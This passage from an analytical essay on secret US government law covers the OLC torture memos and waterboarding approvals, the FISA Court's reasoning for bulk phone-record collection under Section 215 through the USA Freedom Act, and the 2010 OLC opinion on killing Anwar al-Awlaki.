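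This inference doesn't work because Congress listed severe pain as one possible warning sign of an emergency and did not say how much pain an emergency causes. A kidney stone can cause severe pain while every organ keeps working, and an organ can fail with little pain.

Bybee and Yoo wrote that an interrogator was guilty of torture only if causing severe pain was his "precise objective." In theory, they argued, an interrogator who knew for certain that he would cause such pain but had a different goal would not be guilty, though they conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from his knowledge. They also wrote that an honest belief that no severe pain would result was a defense even if unreasonable, although a reasonable belief would be easier to prove.

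The lawyers supported their argument with a distinction the Supreme Court had drawn between acting "because of" a result and acting "in spite of" it. But this distinction counts against them in the case that mattered most, when an interrogator hurts a prisoner to make him talk. The interrogator acts because of the pain, since he expects it to get him the answer.

At the end of the memo, Bybee and Yoo argued that prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally interfere with the president's power as commander in chief, much as Yoo had argued about wiretaps. They also thought that necessity or self-defense could excuse conduct that violated the statute. In a companion letter to Gonzales, Yoo advised that the Senate's understanding had reduced the treaty obligation on torture to the same standard as the statute (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002), so interrogators who complied with the statute,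 as OLC read it, would also comply with the treaty's ban on torture.

### Ten techniques for Abu Zubaydah

The same day, Bybee signed a classified letter to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel. The letter, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), confirmed advice the office had given orally on July 24 and 26. It covered ten techniques, including the waterboard. Interrogators could also grab Zubaydah by the collar, hold his face, slap him, push him into a flexible false wall, make him stand or kneel in tiring positions, and keep him awake for up to 11 days. They could shut him in a dark box for up to 18 hours, or in a smaller one for up to two. Since he seemed to fear insects, they could put a harmless one in the box with him, but could not lead him to believe that its sting would kill him or cause severe pain.

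Waterboarding meant strapping the detainee to a sloping bench, covering his nose and mouth with a cloth, and pouring water on it for 20 to 40 seconds at a time. The CIA told OLC that this set off an automatic sensation of drowning. Bybee accepted that description but concluded that the procedure did not inflict severe physical pain or suffering. He read the statute as treating "pain or suffering" as a single concept, so a procedure that caused no pain caused no suffering either. He added that suffering usually implies something prolonged, and each application was brief.

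Bybee had more difficulty with mental pain, because he agreed that waterboarding was a threat of imminent death, one of the four acts listed in the torture statute. He concluded that it fell outside the definition of torture only because he did not expect the mental harm to last for months or years. His evidence came from military survival schools. Of 26,829 students who went through Air Force training between 1992 and 2001, instructors had withdrawn 0.14 percent for psychological reasons. But those students knew that their own side ran the course and that it would end, and most had not been waterboarded, since the Air Force data did not cover that technique. For waterboarding, Bybee relied on what the CIA told him about Navy training. To address these differences, he cited the CIA's psychological profile of Zubaydah, which described him as unusually resilient.

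Under Bybee's reading of specific intent, relying on experts was evidence of good faith. He therefore treated the CIA's consultations with psychologists as proof that its officers did not intend lasting harm. By the same logic, interrogators could now cite Bybee's letter as evidence of their own good faith. Bybee told Rizzo that this was OLC's best reading of the law, but cautioned that no court had interpreted the statute and nobody had been prosecuted under it.

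In July 2002, CIA lawyers asked the Justice Department to promise in advance that it would not prosecute. Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's Criminal Division, refused. An opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was the closest substitute, though it gave weaker protection. The department's ethics investigators later found that OLC had added the sections on presidential power and criminal defenses to its draft after Chertoff's refusal.

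### The leak and the replacements

Goitein recounts that The Washington Post disclosed the memo to Gonzales on June 8, 2004, a few weeks after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq appeared around the world. Goldsmith withdrew it that month, and Comey asked for a replacement that the department could publish.

Daniel Levin, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) after Goldsmith, signed the replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*, on December 30, 2004. He called torture abhorrent, rejected the comparison with organ failure, and accepted that severe physical suffering could be distinct from severe physical pain. He dropped the discussion of presidential power and defenses as unnecessary. But in a footnote he wrote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe "that any of their conclusions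 would be different" under the new standards.

Readers of the published memo could not have known that one of those conclusions allowed waterboarding, which remained secretly permitted even though the public rule had changed. Yoo pointed out the footnote in his 2006 book, *War by Other Means*, and wrote that the differences between the opinions were for appearances' sake.

In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, signed three classified memos for the CIA. On May 10 he approved 13 techniques, first individually and then in combination. By then the list included forced nudity, dousing with cold water, and up to 180 hours without sleep. For the combined memo, OLC had a CIA fax describing a typical interrogation. According to The Torture Database, an online archive of government documents, the fax described a session in which interrogators might push a prisoner into the wall up to 30 times.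 Comey objected to the combined memo and warned, in emails that later reached the press, that it would come back to haunt the department. On May 30 Bradbury (2005) concluded in *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16* that the treaty's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment did not apply at the CIA's foreign sites, and that the techniques would not violate it even if it did.

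In December 2005 Congress, which had not seen the memos, responded to part of their reasoning by banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody, wherever the person was held. Six months later, in *Hamdan*, the Supreme Court held that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions covered al-Qaeda prisoners. The ruling exposed interrogators to prosecution for war crimes until Congress narrowed the War Crimes Act that autumn. In July 2007 Bradbury signed another classified memo that took account of the new rules. It dropped waterboarding and approved six techniques, including slaps, a restricted diet and up to 96 hours without sleep.

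President Barack Obama ended the program two days after taking office in January 2009 and barred interrogators from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law since September 11, 2001, unless the Attorney General provided further guidance. On April 15, *Withdrawal of Four Opinions on CIA Interrogations* (Barron, 2009) formally withdrew the classified letter on Zubaydah and the three memos of May 2005. OLC had reviewed them because the government was considering releasing them, and it published them the next day.

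### Facts that only the CIA could supply

Bybee had written that his advice was limited to the facts the CIA gave him and might not apply if they changed. The CIA had told him, among other things, that its interrogation team was certain Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks, that Zubaydah showed no willingness to say more, and that interrogators would not repeat any technique substantially.

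The Democratic staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years comparing the CIA's claims about the program with the agency's own cables and emails. The published summary of their *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information about the techniques, their physical effects, the conditions in its prisons and the value of the intelligence. It also found that the department's Office of Legal Counsel did not verify what it was told and that the CIA rarely corrected errors it discovered.

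The facts of Zubaydah's case differed from those in the letter. When Bybee signed it, the CIA had kept Zubaydah in isolation for more than six weeks without questioning him. Interrogators then waterboarded him at least 83 times in August 2002, a figure Bradbury cited in May 2005. The CIA had told OLC that a prisoner on the waterboard would not breathe in water, but during one session Zubaydah became unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth. The CIA eventually concluded that he had never been a member of al-Qaeda. Bybee had based his advice on Zubaydah's psychological profile, but the agency used its harsh techniques on at least 39 of the 119 prisoners the committee counted.

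A classified 2004 review by the CIA's inspector general described unauthorized or undocumented techniques such as mock executions, pressure points and blowing smoke at prisoners. The agency's internal oversight therefore worked to a degree, and by 2005 OLC had more accurate information about the waterboard than Bybee had in 2002. Bradbury still reapproved the technique, with tighter limits on how often interrogators could use it.

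John Brennan, the CIA's director, answered the committee in June 2013, before it published the summary. The CIA (2013) denied deliberately misrepresenting the program to Congress or the executive branch. It admitted that a limited number of its statements had been inaccurate or imprecise, and that it had never made a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked. It conceded a conflict of interest, since the contractors who helped design and use the techniques also judged whether prisoners were fit to undergo them. Brennan's reviewers blamed the worst failures on the program's first months and complained that the committee's staff had worked entirely from documents. The staff had interviewed no participants because a criminal investigation was under way.

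That complaint matters more for the question of motive, which documents alone may not settle, than for the number of waterboard sessions or the date when questioning stopped, which come from the CIA's own records. The committee's Republicans also disputed many of the study's findings, but Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) described their *Minority Views* as a critique of the study and not a separate investigation. An internal CIA review had found "numerous inaccuracies" in the agency's claims about effectiveness, according to a committee statement in Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014).

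As with the wiretapping memos, secrecy excluded almost everyone who could have corrected the facts. If OLC had published its reasoning, even without Zubaydah's name, doctors could have questioned the claim about lasting harm, and survival instructors could have explained how their students differed from prisoners. FBI agents who had questioned Zubaydah that spring knew the facts but had no say in the opinion. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, asked the CIA for more information after a briefing in 2002 but never received it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) describes how officials considered his requests knowing he was about to leave the post.

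The CIA's own lawyers also misread secret authority. A classified directive that Bush signed in September 2001 let the agency capture and detain certain terrorists, but CIA lawyers interpreted its scope in different ways. The agency detained some people under the wrong standard, including Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen it had mistaken for someone else. Brennan's reviewers acknowledged that the agency found and corrected the legal mistake only after an internal inquiry into his case.

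### Who answered for the memos

The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, investigated the memos for about five years. It reported in July 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by violating his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of the same duty. The department had deleted most of Yoo's emails from the period, and investigators could not recover them.

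Yoo and Bybee had a serious defense. Congress had used an undefined word, no court had explained it, and the Senate had deliberately kept the definition of torture narrow. The Reagan administration had proposed limiting torture to "excruciating and agonizing" pain, although the Senate adopted milder wording in 1990. The CIA was reporting a threat as high as before September 11, and it needed a clear line rather than a general condemnation of cruelty. In April 2009 Bybee said publicly that he still thought the conclusions were legally correct. The following year he told the House Judiciary Committee that the CIA had gone beyond what he approved, including in how often it used the waterboard. Both men could also point out that Levin and Bradbury had criticized or replaced their reasoning but kept the results.

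That last point is weaker than it looks, because the later lawyers also depended on the CIA for their facts. The defense explains the narrow definition of torture better than it explains the sections on presidential power, which were unnecessary for deciding whether ten techniques were legal.

David Margolis, the department's most senior career official, overruled the ethics office in January 2010. He found significant flaws in the memos but concluded that the investigators had not identified a clear standard that the lawyers had knowingly or recklessly violated. He reduced the finding to poor judgment, so the department did not refer Yoo or Bybee to state bar authorities for discipline. He wrote that Yoo's case was a close question and that he feared Yoo's loyalty to his own ideology had clouded his view of his duty to his client. Bybee had been a federal appeals judge since 2003, and Yoo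 had returned to teaching law at Berkeley.

The interrogators had more protection than the lawyers. The 2005 law that banned cruel treatment also gave officials a defense if they had not known that an authorized practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. It made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in that judgment. When Obama released the memos in April 2009, he said the government would not prosecute officers who had relied on them in good faith. This protection remained after OLC had withdrawn every opinion behind it, which helps explain why the reported immunity language in a 2025 memo on boat strikes attracted attention.

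In theory, the protection stopped at the limits OLC had set. In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder asked John Durham, a federal prosecutor, to examine whether CIA officers had broken the law by exceeding them. Durham reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners and recommended full criminal investigations into two deaths. One was reportedly that of Gul Rahman, who died in November 2002 at a CIA prison. The agency later conceded that management there had failed at every level. Holder closed both cases without charges in August 2012, saying that the admissible evidence would not be enough to convict anyone. David Passaro, a contractor, was the only person connected with the CIA to be convicted over a prisoner's treatment in these years. He had beaten an Afghan detainee with a flashlight at an army base, outside the program that the memos covered.

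## The FISA Court and the phone records of nearly every American, 2004–2015

Executive branch lawyers wrote the secret law behind the wiretapping and the interrogations, but the government obtained stronger legal backing for collecting phone records through a series of orders from federal judges. The NSA began collecting the records in bulk in October 2001 as part of Stellar Wind, on President Bush's authority alone. In May 2006, the FISA Court began authorizing the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

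### What Section 215 said

Section 215 let the FBI ask the court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things," including records and documents, for a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. The 2001 version required the FBI only to state that it wanted the records for such an investigation. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006, it required the FBI to present facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation." An early inquiry that the FBI calls a threat assessment did not count as an authorized investigation.

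Some members of Congress thought the new test was too weak. Feingold called it "an extremely low bar." Several senators wanted to require the FBI to show that the records had some link to a suspected terrorist or foreign agent, but Congress rejected the proposal. The public debate was about how close that link had to be. Two months later, the FISA Court approved the collection of phone records in bulk, using reasoning that one of its judges had developed in 2004 for a different kind of data.

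### The internet metadata opinion of July 2004

After the Justice Department's revolt in March 2004, the administration sought a judge's approval to resume collecting internet metadata in bulk under the part of FISA that covers pen registers. A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialed on one telephone, but since 2001 the legal definition had also covered the addressing information on emails. To use one, the government had to certify that the information was relevant to an ongoing terrorism investigation, but it did not need probable cause.

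Judge Kollar-Kotelly granted the request in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 87-page *Opinion and Order*. Officials blacked out the date before releasing the opinion, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, they left the date, July 14, 2004, legible in a compliance notice from 2009.

The government argued that she could check only whether the certification contained the right words. She found this unpersuasive, but didn't have to rule on it because the government had also explained why it thought the data relevant. She accepted that the volume was "enormous" and that most of the messages would have nothing to do with terrorism. She also accepted that her reading of the definition of a pen register allowed "an exceptionally broad form of collection." She saw no sign that Congress had thought about bulk collection when it rewrote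 the definition, but decided that this was no reason to depart from the text.

On relevance, Kollar-Kotelly relied on the NSA's account of how it searched for unknown terrorists. The agency said that their emails were somewhere among billions of pieces of data, and that analysts could not know in advance where. If the NSA began monitoring an account only after finding it suspicious, it would miss the account's earlier contacts, which analysts could look up in an archive. Kollar-Kotelly concluded that the NSA had to collect the unrelated messages to find the few related ones, and that "relevant" did not require a "tight fit" between the amount collected and the amount related to terrorism.

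Like Yoo, Kollar-Kotelly cited the Supreme Court's rulings upholding checkpoints to support this. At one checkpoint, police had stopped 126 cars and arrested two drunk drivers. At another, immigration agents had found deportable migrants in 171 of about 146,000 vehicles. She reasoned that if such low success rates were acceptable at checkpoints, they could be acceptable here. But those cases were about whether the Constitution allowed a search, and she had to decide whether Congress had authorized one. Drivers at a checkpoint also know they have been stopped and can complain afterwards.

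She did limit how analysts could use the archive. They could search it only by starting from an account for which they had a "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group. They could not base that suspicion on an American's constitutionally protected speech, such as sermons or online posts. She also warned that her decision was not a precedent for collecting the content of messages in bulk, which left open whether it could be one for collecting other kinds of metadata.

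In a later opinion on the same program, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the government's "frequent failures to comply" with the court's authorizations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*, the government let the authorization lapse in the fall of 2009 while it worked on the problems, and the program ended in 2011.

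### The phone records order of May 2006

On May 11, 2006, USA Today reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone calls, but the government did not confirm it. On May 23, the Justice Department filed a legal memo with the FISA Court asking for the same records under Section 215. The court's order is dated the next day. Judges usually see a draft before the formal application, so the judge may have had more than a day to consider the request.

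The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by an independent agency inside the executive branch, describes the 2006 application as relying heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's reasoning. Applied to telephones, the argument has five steps:

1. Terrorists use telephones, and some of their calls begin or end in the United States.
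2. Investigators do not know all of the terrorists' numbers.
3. When the NSA learns of one number, it can find the others by looking at whom that number called in the past, and whom those people called. It can do so only if somebody has kept the records of everyone's calls.
4. The whole database is therefore necessary to the investigation.
5. Whatever is necessary to an investigation is relevant to it, so every record in the database is relevant.

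The Justice Department concluded that all the metadata was relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection." The early steps of this argument are reasonable, but the last one judges relevance by how the records are searched instead of by what they contain. A record of a call to a dentist in Ohio has no bearing on any terrorism case. It becomes relevant only because the NSA prefers a search method that needs a complete set of records, and the same reasoning could justify collecting an even larger set.

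In *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a white paper published after the program became known, the U.S. government said that the argument for bulk collection did not extend to medical or library records, because every call connects two numbers, whereas one patient's file does not connect to another's. That difference is real, but bank transfers and emails also connect two parties. In November 2013, newspapers reported that the CIA was using Section 215 to collect records of international money transfers in bulk.

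The 2006 order set detailed rules for handling the records, but the court issued no opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed their collection. The court had to renew the order about every 90 days. By August 2013 it had done so 34 times, through 14 different judges, and the government often cited those figures. None of the 14 had explained in writing why Section 215 allowed bulk collection, and no one had argued against it before them.

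The court did write an opinion in December 2008 on a narrower question, whether the Electronic Communications Privacy Act blocked the program. The act forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not on the list. Judge Reggie Walton decided that the act did not block the program. He reasoned that Congress already let the FBI demand some phone records with a letter and no court order, so it would have been odd to forbid the same demand when a judge had approved it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later disagreed, because the statute lists its exceptions.

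### One number, three hops

The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when, and for how long. They did not include what anyone said, customers' names, or the location of a cell phone. The orders covered nearly all the records of certain phone companies, including those of purely local calls, and the NSA could keep the records for five years.

An analyst could search the database only by starting from a number that one of 22 designated officials had linked to a terrorist group on reasonable suspicion. The NSA called this number a seed. The search returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third).

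If each number is in contact with 75 others and no contacts overlap, one seed number leads to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 (75 × 75) at the second, and 421,875 (75 × 75 × 75) at the third.

In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds, a figure the U.S. government offered as proof of restraint. At 421,875 numbers per seed, 300 seeds would reach about 126 million numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board made a similar calculation and arrived at more than 120 million. These figures are estimates of the program's possible reach, not counts of what the NSA retrieved. Overlap among friends' contacts reduces the total. A seed that had once called an airline would increase it, although the rules let technicians look for such busy numbers and flag them as unwanted.

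In November 2012 the court approved an automated process that put query results into a separate database called the corporate store. Trained analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without any suspicion about the number they entered, and the court's orders did not require a record of each search. The government's statement that people saw only a "tiny fraction" of the records could still be true, but the suspicion requirement, which was meant to compensate for collecting everything, no longer applied to any number found within three hops of a seed.

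The NSA had also broken the earlier rules. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been comparing incoming records every day against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them met the suspicion standard. Walton wrote that March that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively," and for about six months he generally made the NSA seek approval for each search. The government attributed such violations to human error and complicated technology. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no significant intentional misuse and blamed the program's complexity and scale. Good faith matters less to the legal argument than to a judgment of the NSA's staff, because the court had relied on strict search rules to offset a very loose rule on collection.

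### What members of Congress could read and say

Congress renewed Section 215 in February 2010 and again in May 2011 without changing its wording. The government later argued that these votes had approved the secret interpretation. Under the doctrine of ratification, courts presume that when Congress reenacts a law, it knows and accepts how judges have interpreted it.

The argument has some basis. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a classified briefing paper for all members of Congress to read, and in February 2011 it sent an updated version. The 2011 paper stated that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies," including calls within the United States, and mentioned past compliance problems. Before the 2010 vote, the heads of both committees wrote to their colleagues that the 2009 paper was available. Members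 who read it in the secure office would have learned what the NSA was doing, but they could not have read a FISA Court opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it, because the court had not written one.

On February 8, 2011, before the vote to renew Section 215, the Senate committee told all senators about the updated paper. The House committee, chaired by Mike Rogers, did not send representatives an equivalent letter. About 90 of them had first taken office that January, so they had not received the 2010 letter either. The committee later said it had invited all members to classified briefings before the vote. The House renewed Section 215 by 250 votes to 153. A switch of 49 votes would have reversed the result, but nobody can know how many representatives would have voted differently if they had received the letter.

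Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, members of the Intelligence Committee, knew about the program and opposed it but could not describe it publicly. In March 2010 Wyden told the Senate that "relevant" was so broad that it "could potentially" let the government collect information on large numbers of law-abiding Americans, although he knew the government was already doing so. In May 2011 he warned that people would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, and Udall said Americans would be alarmed. The Constitution would have protected either senator from prosecution for revealing the program in a speech on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished him for it.

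A Justice Department spokesman replied to such criticism in 2011 that Section 215 was "not a secret law" and that the department was not carrying it out under its own secret legal opinions. This was accurate only in a narrow sense, because the law's text was public and the secret interpretation had come from a court.

On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing of the Intelligence Committee, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper answered, "No, sir," then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before and offered him a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but he did not correct it publicly until the program had leaked. He then said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, and later that he had been thinking of a different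 program, which collected the content of communications. His defenders say Wyden asked a question that had no lawful public answer, but Clapper could have declined to answer or offered to reply in private. Committee members who had followed their briefings knew he was wrong, but the same secrecy rules kept them from saying so.

### The leak and the first public opinion

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a FISA Court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given to its reporters. The order required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The government confirmed the program within days and published its white paper on August 9.

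Judge Claire Eagan had renewed the program on July 19. On August 29 she issued the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* and asked the court to publish it. It came seven years after the first order and was the first opinion to explain why the court thought Section 215 allowed bulk collection.

Eagan addressed the constitutional question first. Like Yoo, she relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, and she held that if one customer had no privacy right in the numbers dialed, millions of customers together had none either.

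Congress had not defined "relevant," so Eagan gave the word its ordinary meaning and accepted the government's definition, that information is relevant if it "bears upon, or is pertinent to" an investigation. She noted that Section 215 required neither specific facts nor materiality, unlike the law for criminal cases, which requires "specific and articulable facts" showing that phone or email records are both relevant and material. Before 2001 the law on business records had required specific facts about a foreign agent, but Congress had removed that requirement. Eagan concluded that the remaining standard was low and that the government met it, because terrorists used phones and the NSA needed the whole collection to find their connections.

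Her comparison shows that Congress wanted a lower standard than the criminal one, but not how much lower. Not requiring the FBI to prove that a record is important is very different from letting it take every record.

Eagan also relied on the court's earlier rulings, but officials blacked out their names before releasing her opinion in September, so its first readers could not tell which cases she was quoting. One was Kollar-Kotelly's opinion, which the government did not declassify until November. *Problems with the FISC's Newly-Declassified Opinion on Bulk Collection of Internet Metadata*, written the next day on the national security law blog Lawfare, noted that the statute behind Kollar-Kotelly's opinion gave very little protection to privacy.

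She found further support in the fact that no phone company had ever challenged a Section 215 order, although the law allowed it. The companies were poorly placed to speak for their customers, because they had to keep the orders secret and the records were about the customers rather than the companies.

Finally, Eagan held that Congress had ratified the program in 2011. She thought it unnecessary to ask how many members had read the briefing paper, since each "knew or had the opportunity to know" about the program. For the 2011 vote, she inferred this opportunity from the Justice Department's letters to the committees, which said that the paper should be available to all members. She cited no notice to ordinary House members that year, and there had been none. A footnote in the government's white paper, published three weeks before her opinion, mentions a 2011 notice to senators but no comparable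 notice to the House. Eagan wrote that she had not reviewed the white paper.

### The privacy board

Congress had created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review how counterterrorism programs affect civil liberties, but the board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before the Guardian story. On January 23, 2014, after classified briefings and a demonstration at the NSA, the board published its findings on the phone records program.

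A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons. First, the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Second, treating all of them as relevant required a definition of the word that was "circular" and "unlimited in scope." Third, the orders required companies to deliver new records every day, although the statute covered records they already had. Fourth, the statute let the FBI obtain records, but the NSA received them.

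The second reason is the most serious, and the third and fourth are closer to procedural objections. The government had a fair answer to the third, that it could have asked the court for a new order each morning and obtained the same records with more paperwork.

The majority also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the interpretation. It held that the ratification doctrine could not justify an interpretation that contradicted the statute's text, and that applying the doctrine to a secret interpretation would prevent citizens from knowing what the law was and holding their representatives responsible for it.

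The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It found that in seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly, the records gave investigators more leads on people they already knew about, or helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection.

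Two of the board's five members dissented from the finding of illegality, according to press reports reposted in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. The privacy group EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) described the finding on usefulness as unanimous, but the dissenters saw more value in the program than that description suggests. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a program's worth could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an unknown plot. That is a reasonable way to judge a kind of insurance, but it would carry more weight if the government had not told judges the program was necessary.

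The White House said that it disagreed with the board about legality, but it had already conceded part of the policy argument. On January 17, President Obama had announced that searches would stop at two hops and that a judge would have to approve each seed, except in emergencies. Again assuming 75 contacts per number, 300 seeds would then reach about 1.7 million numbers.

### The courts

Lawsuits against Stellar Wind had failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. The leaked order solved that problem for the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer. It sued six days after the Guardian story, in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

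Judge William Pauley, in New York, dismissed the suit in December 2013. He accepted the government's interpretation of "relevant" and held that Congress had let only the companies, not their customers, challenge these orders. Eleven days earlier, Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, had ruled in another case that the program was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court later set Leon's ruling aside because the plaintiffs had used a different branch of Verizon from the one named in the leaked order.

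The government's best argument was that courts had long interpreted "relevant" broadly. Its white paper cites a grand jury subpoena for a year of wire transfers above $1,000 from a Kansas City business, and another for 15,000 patient files in a fraud case. Courts had upheld both, although most of the people in the records had done nothing wrong. The government admitted that none of its examples came near the scale of the phone program, and that they did not show that an ordinary investigation could collect records on that scale.

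On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, unanimously reversed Pauley and held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted." Even the largest subpoenas the government cited were limited to a particular business or period, while the phone orders had no such limits. Lynch also reasoned that if every record were relevant to counterterrorism in general, forever, the statute's words "authorized investigation" and its exclusion of threat assessments would have no effect.

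The Second Circuit also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the program, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about it. The court did not rule on whether the program was constitutional, and it declined to order the NSA to stop, since Section 215 was due to expire on June 1 and Congress was already debating what to do.

The next appeals court to rule on the program's legality did so in the case of the one suspect the program had arguably helped to find. Basaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver, was convicted in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. The FBI had closed an earlier inquiry into him but opened a new one after a tip from the NSA. In June 2013 an FBI official cited the case to Congress as a success for the program.

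In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the Second Circuit that the program had violated FISA, and said it may well have violated the Fourth Amendment too. The government had argued that *Smith* settled the constitutional question and that the phone records had not led to the trial evidence. The court accepted the second argument and upheld the convictions. After reading the classified file, the judges added that it did not support any impression officials' public statements might have given that the metadata played an important part in the case.

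### The ban on bulk collection

When the government asked the FISA Court in June 2015 to restart the program for a short transition, Judge Michael Mosman granted the request. He wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit, whose decisions do not bind the FISA Court. For a few months, the two courts had opposite interpretations of the same sentence, one in a published appeals court opinion and the other in a FISA Court order.

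By then Congress had changed the law. Section 215 lapsed on June 1, and the next day the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act 67 to 32. The House had already passed it 338 to 88. The act restored Section 215 until 2019 but required every application to name a "specific selection term," such as a person, an account or a device, that narrows the request as far as reasonably practicable. It put the same condition on pen registers, which ruled out the argument that Kollar-Kotelly had accepted in 2004. The act also required the government to publish significant FISA Court opinions.

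The phone companies would now keep the records. If the government had reasonable suspicion about a number and a judge approved, it could obtain the records within two hops of that number. Opponents of the act warned that searches across several companies would be slower and that the companies might not keep records long enough. Congress gave the NSA 180 days to switch to the new system, and the agency stopped collecting phone records in bulk on November 28, 2015.

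## Memos on killing: Anwar al-Awlaki in 2010 and the boat strikes of 2025

Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) have also decided in secret when the government may kill people far from a battlefield. In 2010 they approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, and a court published much of their reasoning four years later. In 2025 they approved military attacks on boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. Their memo on the boat strikes was still secret in December 2026, although officials had been citing it for more than a year.

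### The law against murdering Americans abroad

Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric born in New Mexico, moved to Yemen in 2004 and joined al-Qaeda's branch there. US officials said he had helped direct the failed attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on December 25, 2009, but the government never charged him. By the spring of 2010, newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration had authorized the CIA to kill him.

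A 1994 statute, section 1119 of the federal criminal code, appeared to make killing al-Awlaki a crime. It applies to any American who "kills or attempts to kill a national of the United States" in another country, and it sets the punishment under the ordinary federal laws on murder and manslaughter. Congress wanted to prosecute Americans who killed other Americans abroad and came home before local authorities could try them. The statute contains no exception for soldiers or intelligence officers.

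OLC's first, brief opinion on al-Awlaki, from February 2010, did not discuss section 1119. The New York Times reported in 2013 that David Barron, the acting head of OLC, and his deputy Martin Lederman considered the statute after reading a blog post by the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who argued that the planned killing would be murder under it. If that account is right, Heller exposed a gap in an opinion he could not read, and he could do so only because the press had reported the plan.

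Barron signed a longer opinion on July 16, 2010. Section 1119 uses another section's definition of murder, "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought." Barron reasoned that the word "unlawful" excludes killings covered by justifications that courts have long recognized. One is public authority, the rule that officials do not commit a crime when they do something the law empowers them to do. For example, a police officer may break the speed limit to chase a suspect even if the traffic law doesn't mention police.

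This step is sound, because without it an American soldier who shot a US citizen serving in an enemy army abroad would be guilty of murder. But it shows only that some official killings fall outside section 1119. Barron still had to show that the law empowered someone to kill al-Awlaki.

For the military, Barron relied on the authorization of force that Congress passed after September 11, the same law that Goldsmith had used to justify wiretapping. He argued that al-Awlaki was a leader of an enemy force covered by that law. He read the Supreme Court's *Hamdi* decision as allowing the government to treat a citizen as an enemy fighter, and said the conflict could extend to Yemen because al-Qaeda's branch was planning attacks from there. The Pentagon had also told him that it would follow the laws of war, which include limiting harm to civilians and accepting offers of surrender. He concluded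 that a soldier who killed al-Awlaki on these terms would be acting with public authority.

The argument is weakest where it relies on Congress's authorization of force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, because al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch took its later form only in 2009. Barron treated the branch as part of al-Qaeda, or at least as a group fighting on its side.

The CIA was a harder case because its officers lack a soldier's legal immunity for killing in war. Officials blacked out most of this part of the opinion before releasing it. In the surviving text, Barron treated the agency like the military because it too would be attacking a leader of an enemy force in the same armed conflict. He argued in a footnote that a killing does not violate the laws of war merely because the killer lacks a soldier's immunity. Military prosecutors at Guantánamo were then using nearly the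 opposite theory against Omar Khadr, a Canadian captured at fifteen. They charged him with murder for killing an American soldier without being a lawful fighter.

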